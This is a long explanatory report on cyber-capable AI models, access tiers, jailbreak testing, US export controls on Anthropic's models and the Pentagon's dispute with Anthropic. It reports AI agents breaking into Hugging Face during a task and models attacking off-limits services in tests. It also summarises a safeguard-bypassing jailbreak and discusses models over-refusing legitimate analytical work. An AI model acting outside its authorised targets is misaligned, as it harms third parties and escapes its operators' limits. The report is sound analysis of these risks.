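Removing the classifiers therefore made almost no difference to this kind of work, because GPT-5.6 Sol still refused. OpenAI chose requests that it expected a general model to refuse, so the test doesn't show how much Blue helps with everyday defence. But the result explains why penetration testers wanted a different model.

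Extra training can also make a model more skilled. GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly refused fewer requests than GPT-5.5 and wasn't much better at hacking. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find and combine unknown flaws. It did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits, but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes partly to shorter and less detailed reports.

GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra, followed on 5 November. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a remote target, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Mozilla rated the 81 Firefox flaws as high severity, and earlier AI models had already searched the browser repeatedly. OpenAI also used GPT-6 Cyber to develop exploits for 948 flaws in the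 Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. That search cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. This is roughly $1,300 per flaw.

A drawback of separate models is that anyone who stole the weights of GPT-6 Cyber would have a skilled hacking model with many of the refusals already trained out. With an ordinary model, a thief would first have to remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

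The need for separate models may also be shrinking. Red customers now get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra itself, and the stricter treatment of flagged accounts shows that OpenAI can train one model to refuse some users more often than others.

### When the customer is honest and the model goes too far

Checking users' identities does not stop a model from attacking the wrong target on its own. In July, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while working on an assigned task. A penetration tester with a valid contract could cause the same kind of harm if her model strayed from her client's network into someone else's.

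OpenAI therefore trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets that a researcher has authorised. To test this, it gave the model a hard task in an environment with services that were easy to break into but off limits. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked a forbidden service in 5.51% of runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07% of runs, and never when OpenAI added its safety instructions.

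This is a large improvement on a test that OpenAI designed around a known failure. On real networks, the model can go wrong in many other ways, such as by mistaking a supplier's server for the client's. OpenAI still recommends that customers run the model in an isolated environment and have people check high-risk actions.

### GPT-6.2 Astra goes on general sale

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, and "Critical" is the top rating for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to get this rating, and GPT-6 Cyber has it too.

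On 17 November, twelve days after it limited GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers, OpenAI released another Critical model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to ordinary paying users. The system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes Astra and its lighter version, GPT-6.2 Sol, as "the most capable models we've released for cybersecurity tasks". Taken literally, that would make them more capable at these tasks than GPT-6 Cyber.

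GPT-6.2 Astra clearly outperformed GPT-6 Astra on at least one test in the system card. OpenAI had the models attack recently published flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae. GPT-6.2 Sol, which costs a quarter as much to use, reached 50.5%. But the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra in its own evaluation, and no model solved the 15 hardest challenges, which involved fully protected targets.

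PYMNTS, which covers the payments industry, concluded that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as their defenders. This is true of the model's underlying skill, but customers without Red access can't use it freely. By default, GPT-6.2 Astra refuses more high-risk requests than its predecessor did. OpenAI concedes that this blocks some legitimate research and makes the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. Only Red customers can get these refusals reduced, so a Blue customer who switched to the newer model could find it less helpful.

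The two releases are therefore consistent if the tiers restrict a model's willingness to help and don't depend on its skill alone. But then the tiers are only as strong as the refusals and classifiers, and the evidence on those is mixed. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests before the September launch, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and the classifiers and account monitoring are partly meant to stop people who keep trying.

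Early versions of both GPT-6.2 models were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra. In response, OpenAI changed which requests the models refuse, but Mowshowitz thinks this only partly solved the problem.

### The UK test without safeguards

In December the UK's AI Security Institute published a test of what these models can do without restrictions. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The model started on a computer connected to the network, with no login details. It had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the part of the network holding the company's research.

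Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15 hours and cost $168, while the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

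The test was easier than the institute intended because a configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems without first breaking through the outer ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits: no human or AI defenders were watching for intruders, one set of Windows protections was off, and the network was small and used no cloud services. However, the institute thinks the models could do better with a larger budget or a human guiding them.

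The institute's summary, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), cautions that results with the safeguards disabled do not reflect how the models perform in public use. But the results do show how much depends on the safeguards. An attempt costs $168, which would deter almost nobody, so a company with a similar network would have to rely on OpenAI to refuse the attacker and on its own staff to notice an intrusion.

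Well-protected targets also vary in how hard they are to attack. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that in attacks on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the challenges graded hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the highest grade, "Elite". Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks on their own, though he did not think they could reliably defeat any well-defended organisation.

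### Google's staged release and the defenders' head start

A company can also create a tier by giving defenders a new model before releasing it to everyone else. According to Riley, Google gave vetted defenders access first when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September. OpenAI had done something similar that month with GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected Daybreak organisations got the model on 3 September and that OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days".

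A head start helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws. NOAA's strictest conditions give the armed forces at least a year to adapt to a new satellite. A few days is enough time to scan a program for flaws, but often not enough to write a fix, test it and install it on millions of computers. OpenAI therefore combines the head start with lasting limits on who can use the models' most dangerous capabilities.

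Those limits will also be useful only until open-weight models catch up. Haigh cites the AI Security Institute's estimate that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best closed ones, and expects them to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills during 2027. TechCrunch reports that some security researchers already complain that the restrictions on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. When GPT-6 Cyber launched, OpenAI was extending early access to GPT-6 Astra through Blue to more organisations and individual researchers, but its help page still listed standard safeguards on that model for Blue customers unless their organisation also had Red approval.

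## June 2026: the US government restricts AI models by nationality

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who may use their riskiest models by checking customers' identities and work. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used a cruder criterion, nationality, when it required a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls after 18 days, and no court decided whether they were lawful.

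### From a voluntary review to a worldwide shutdown

President Trump had set up a much gentler system on 2 June with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier version allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

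These provisions are voluntary, and one clause bars reading them to authorize compulsory licensing of AI models. But another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used two of those powers.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the company launched the two models. The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required an individual licence to export either model to any country or to release it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including people who might have helped to address the government's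 concern.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide that night. AI companies normally have no reason to ask subscribers for passports, unlike gun dealers, who check identity papers before each sale.

On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter. It let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the models would end up with the wrong people. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, so Mythos, the version without cybersecurity safeguards, came back before the more restricted public version. This is understandable, because officials could list the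 organisations that would use Mythos but not everyone who would use Fable.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Anthropic also promised officials computing power for government tests, staff for joint research, and early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" suggests a licensing system, which the President had disclaimed four weeks earlier.

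### What Amazon found

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor and previously known. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a person close to the company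 told Reuters the government had tested Fable before its launch and approved its release.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If these results are right, an attacker who copied what the Amazon researchers did would have gained almost nothing. But the comparison covers only the results in the report, and a determined attacker might have got more out of the same method. Anthropic believes the method exposed none of the skills that set Mythos apart.

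Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, but two outside experts who saw some of the evidence agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risk beyond those other public models already posed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Combs (2026) reports in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* that at least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics signed a letter of concern.

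Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block Amazon's method. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, evaluated both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI thought highly of safeguards that another part of the department had just treated as inadequate.

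There was still a case for acting quickly. Officials had just learned of a way to bypass the safeguards on a model with Mythos's hacking skills, and they could not know on the first day how widely the method would work. That is a better argument for a short pause for testing than for an open-ended order.

### Rating a jailbreak by what it adds

Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In July Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing. Ratings combine four scores and run from CJS-0 (no real concern) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below.

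| Factor | What it measures | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works for | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the method into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
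| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the method | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it secret |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the scores, and the total sets a minimum rating. The assessor can raise that rating, for example if the developer has no quick way to block the method, but cannot lower it.

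Anthropic illustrates the first factor with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and an attacker has other ways to find it.

By this reasoning, the Amazon method would score at or near zero if Anthropic's tests of other models are right. A company in such a dispute has an obvious reason to favor a scale that gives this result. But the principle is sound for judging a single jailbreak, since blocking an answer protects nobody if the attacker can get it elsewhere.

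The scale is a poorer guide to overall danger. As freely available models improve, a jailbreak that would once have been rated critical could be rated low even if it can still do just as much damage. The GAO made a similar complaint when officials kept raising the supercomputer limits. The draft also doesn't set a level at which a government should step in, which was the question in June.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

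Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown. The first comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), lets officials require a licence by letter if they see an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

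Neither power fitted the order well. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. The 2018 Act requires public notice and consultation with other agencies. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had met these requirements, whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and what would persuade the department to lift the order (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). Judge Fletcher had objected to similar gaps in procedure when she ruled against the encryption rules in 1999.

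A more basic question was whether anything had left the country. When a customer in Toronto sends Fable a prompt, she gets an answer, but the weights and source code stay with Anthropic. BIS had earlier issued opinions that such remote use is not an export, and they were still on its website. Even the AI Diffusion Rule had covered only a model's weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the deemed-export rule, which Lutnick needed to cover foreigners inside the United States. That rule requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The government's best reply would probably rely on distillation. If a foreign company can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, letting the company ask them could amount to handing over the technology.

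The essay answers this by comparing models to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it, slowly and with difficulty, to the source code. It is hard to see why the chance of a similarly laborious copy should bring a model under the rule.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, raises another possibility, that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled, because the EAR's definition of technology includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items. That theory covers dangerous answers, but most people use Fable for harmless work. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which again raises the dispute over the Amazon report. Rozenshtein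 adds that export law applies much more clearly to the weights, but a control on weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that the department lacked the power it had just used. The bill is some evidence of that but not proof, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

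Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with developers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Legion called Fable "integral to building and operating its platform" (MLex, 2026, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*). It argued that the order exceeded the department's legal powers, and that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects. Legion dropped the case in early July, after the controls ended (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). As in Bernstein's case over encryption, the government changed course before a court could settle the main question, so no ruling prevents Commerce from sending a similar letter to another company.

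Some critics think export controls are the wrong tool for software. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that they work only where there are physical choke points, because inspectors can trace goods by serial number. The shutdown is evidence against this for models that run on a company's own servers, since one letter was enough to cut off every user within hours, although the department could not cut off only the users it was worried about.

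### GPT-5.6 Sol and the trusted partners

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers. The government had asked for a limited start, although OpenAI did not think the model crossed the company's own risk threshold. OpenAI agreed but objected to the precedent, writing that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". By August it was offering the model to ordinary customers.

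It is unclear who chose the 20 partners. OpenAI wrote that their participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that it just told officials their names. The Associated Press said the administration had approved them, and Bloomberg attributed the same account to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that some people thought the government was singling out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, officials were also restricting its main competitor, OpenAI, so their concern was not confined to one company. But they did this through a request, whereas they had threatened Anthropic with prosecution.

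In July the dispute widened to cover all new models. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve or reject releases, and that companies still decide when and how widely to release a model. Both accounts may be partly true. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight, which gave it a strong reason to agree to a voluntary request. Planet Labs was in a similar position over its satellite images.

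Companies on the list get early access to a model, so they can repair their systems before attackers get it and start using it before their competitors do. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. Anthropic and OpenAI publish what evidence they expect from applicants to their security programmes, but the executive order gives only broad aims for choosing trusted partners, such as stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, so a bank that was left out would struggle to show that officials had made a mistake.

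In August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the government planned to exempt these models from its testing programme. The report came a day after technology companies met officials at the White House. Such an exemption spares small developers the cost of a review, but it also covers models that nobody can withdraw after release. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

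### The September accord and its deadlines

Trump put more of the responsibility on companies in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general.) The other signatories were leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should have:

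1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including whether it breaks into systems it should not touch.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The text leaves open whether the measures could become law later. Agreeing to outside audits was a notable concession from the administration, which had distrusted the groups likely to carry them out. Sacks, who attended the signing, had called such assessments "pseudoscience".

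None of the four layers concerns which customers may use a model. The accord therefore leaves the trusted-partner arrangements in place and does not stop the Commerce Department from sending another letter. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a move away from the government scrutiny that Trump set up in June and towards what he called "self-policing". On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

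The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the force met the six companies and they agreed on some, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet to review compliance by the same date. The pledges are still voluntary and there is no date by which the auditors must finish, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). A company could therefore meet every December deadline before its auditor had examined any models.

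## Military use of commercial AI models

When the US government limited who could use Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company had been trying since the previous autumn to restrict the government's own use of them. It would not let the armed forces use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that act without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted no such exceptions, and in March 2026 it barred the company from its supply chain. One federal court has since ruled against the Pentagon and another in its favor.

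### What "military-grade" means for a model

A military AI model is much closer to its civilian version than a military GPS receiver or a fighter jet is. The receiver holds keys that a civilian one lacks, and the jet has guns that a private owner must remove. The AI model differs mainly in where it runs, how often it refuses requests and what the contract allows.

Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so an analyst on one can't open the ordinary Claude app. Instead, the supplier provides a copy of the model to run on approved servers inside the network. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on such networks. Before that, the Pentagon spent 18 months vetting the company for a Top Secret facility clearance.

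Ordinary models also refuse too much for this work. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) lists government requests that Claude refused, involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Intelligence analysts routinely handle all three. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had similar trouble because it was using the commercial model.

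Anthropic built Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users that refuse less when they handle classified material. The Pentagon began using them in March 2025. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the models' safeguards differ from those of the commercial version.

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
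|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene |
| What Anthropic sees | Enough to enforce its rules | Neither the prompts nor the risk scores |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's general rules | Fewer restrictions; allows foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations |

Anthropic has less control over the Pentagon than over a freelance security tester with a paid subscription. It can monitor the tester's requests and close her account, but once it has delivered a model to a classified network, it cannot alter the model or shut it down, and it can rely only on contractual promises to limit military use.

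### The two uses Anthropic refused

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A few months later the two sides began discussing a wider rollout on GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

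Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes the second ban as covering systems that, on their own, identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack are met and launch the strike. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic even allowed Claude to be used in weapons development.

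Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each ban. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. That objection could stop applying as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy phone-location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. A model could turn the records of millions of people into a profile of each person, which a few analysts could never do by hand. All of this might be lawful, so a promise to obey the law might not prevent it.

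The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either ban. If that is accurate, it was a poor offer, because an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company's approval.

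The mistrust grew when an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a mission abroad. Press reports identified the mission as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might object to lawful operations. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the mission. The court record doesn't show what the executive's concern was.

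### From an ultimatum to a ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation would imply that Claude is a danger to national security, while using the Act would imply that it is essential.

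Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

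The formal designation on 3 March was narrower. It excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's own systems and from contractors' work for the department, and officials had 180 days to remove its products. The next day Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close here". Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

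### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two laws that had to be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic sued in both on 9 March. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and negotiate its own terms, but objects to being treated as a saboteur for rejecting the Pentagon's terms.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
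|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | Section 4713, from a 2018 supply-chain act |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data theft or other manipulation |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
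| Notice to Anthropic | Inadequate | Adequate |
| Result | Designation struck down, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found little evidence for the Pentagon's fears. Its case rested on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not do this, and the government dropped that claim and argued instead that the company might hide something harmful in a future version.

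That worry is more reasonable, because nobody can read a model's weights and list everything it will refuse to do, and testing can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. But the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The only remaining difference was that officials did not trust Anthropic, and Lin concluded that they had lost trust largely because the company criticised them in public. She granted a permanent injunction but left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

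Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, relied on restrictions that Anthropic openly admits, so the court did not need to find a hidden threat. The company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and those refusals had stopped government users more than once. Katsas held that this training "manipulates" the product under Section 4713. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but ruled that the law depends on what a supplier does, not on its motive.

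Judge Karen Henderson dissented, taking the view that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority's reading is broad, since every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. An agency must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but courts often defer to such findings on national security. In April, when the same judges refused to suspend the ban, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

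For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the Washington ruling does not bar the company from the rest of the government. Lin's injunction still protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its unrelated business with defence contractors.

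On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

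Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic throughout. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using Claude Mythos in April. It is consistent to believe that a model is powerful and its maker unreliable, but it is harder to explain why one defence agency adopted a product that the department was removing as a security risk.

### What OpenAI and others accepted

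The Pentagon had other suppliers besides Anthropic. OpenAI won an agreement worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI received similar ones in July. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil when the platform opened in December. In February 2026 xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work on 27 February, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

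OpenAI said its agreement with the Pentagon protected the same principles that Anthropic was defending. The excerpts it published allow the Pentagon to use the model for all lawful purposes, but prohibit using it to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

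The two companies' terms on weapons would matter most if the rules changed. If the Pentagon rewrote its policy to let drones choose and attack targets on their own, Anthropic's ban would still apply, but OpenAI's contract might loosen because its clause refers to existing policy. OpenAI argued that the contract locked in the rules in force when it was signed, but outsiders can't confirm this without the full text.

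OpenAI relied more on technical control. It said it would serve its models only from the cloud, keep its own safeguards running and involve staff with security clearances. Cloud-only service makes it harder to put a model inside a weapon that must work without a connection, though a model on a remote server can still help choose targets. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the arrangement's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just taken over his company's customer, and his own company had no technical means of enforcing its two bans.

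Both companies, like Google, had become more willing to work with armed forces before 2026. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025.

### A supplier that limits the state

Governments restrict civilian access to most dangerous technologies but exempt themselves. American police forces, for example, can buy new machine guns, while civilians cannot. In the case of Claude, a private company, Anthropic, tried to prevent the US military from using the model for two purposes while selling the same underlying technology to the public.

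Anthropic could try to limit how the Pentagon used Claude because the Pentagon was buying a commercial product. When the government pays a company to design a fighter jet, it writes the specification and is usually the only buyer. Anthropic had developed Claude for businesses and consumers, who supplied most of its income, so it could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. There are precedents outside AI. In 2022, for example, SpaceX declined to extend its Starlink satellite internet service for a Ukrainian attack near Crimea.

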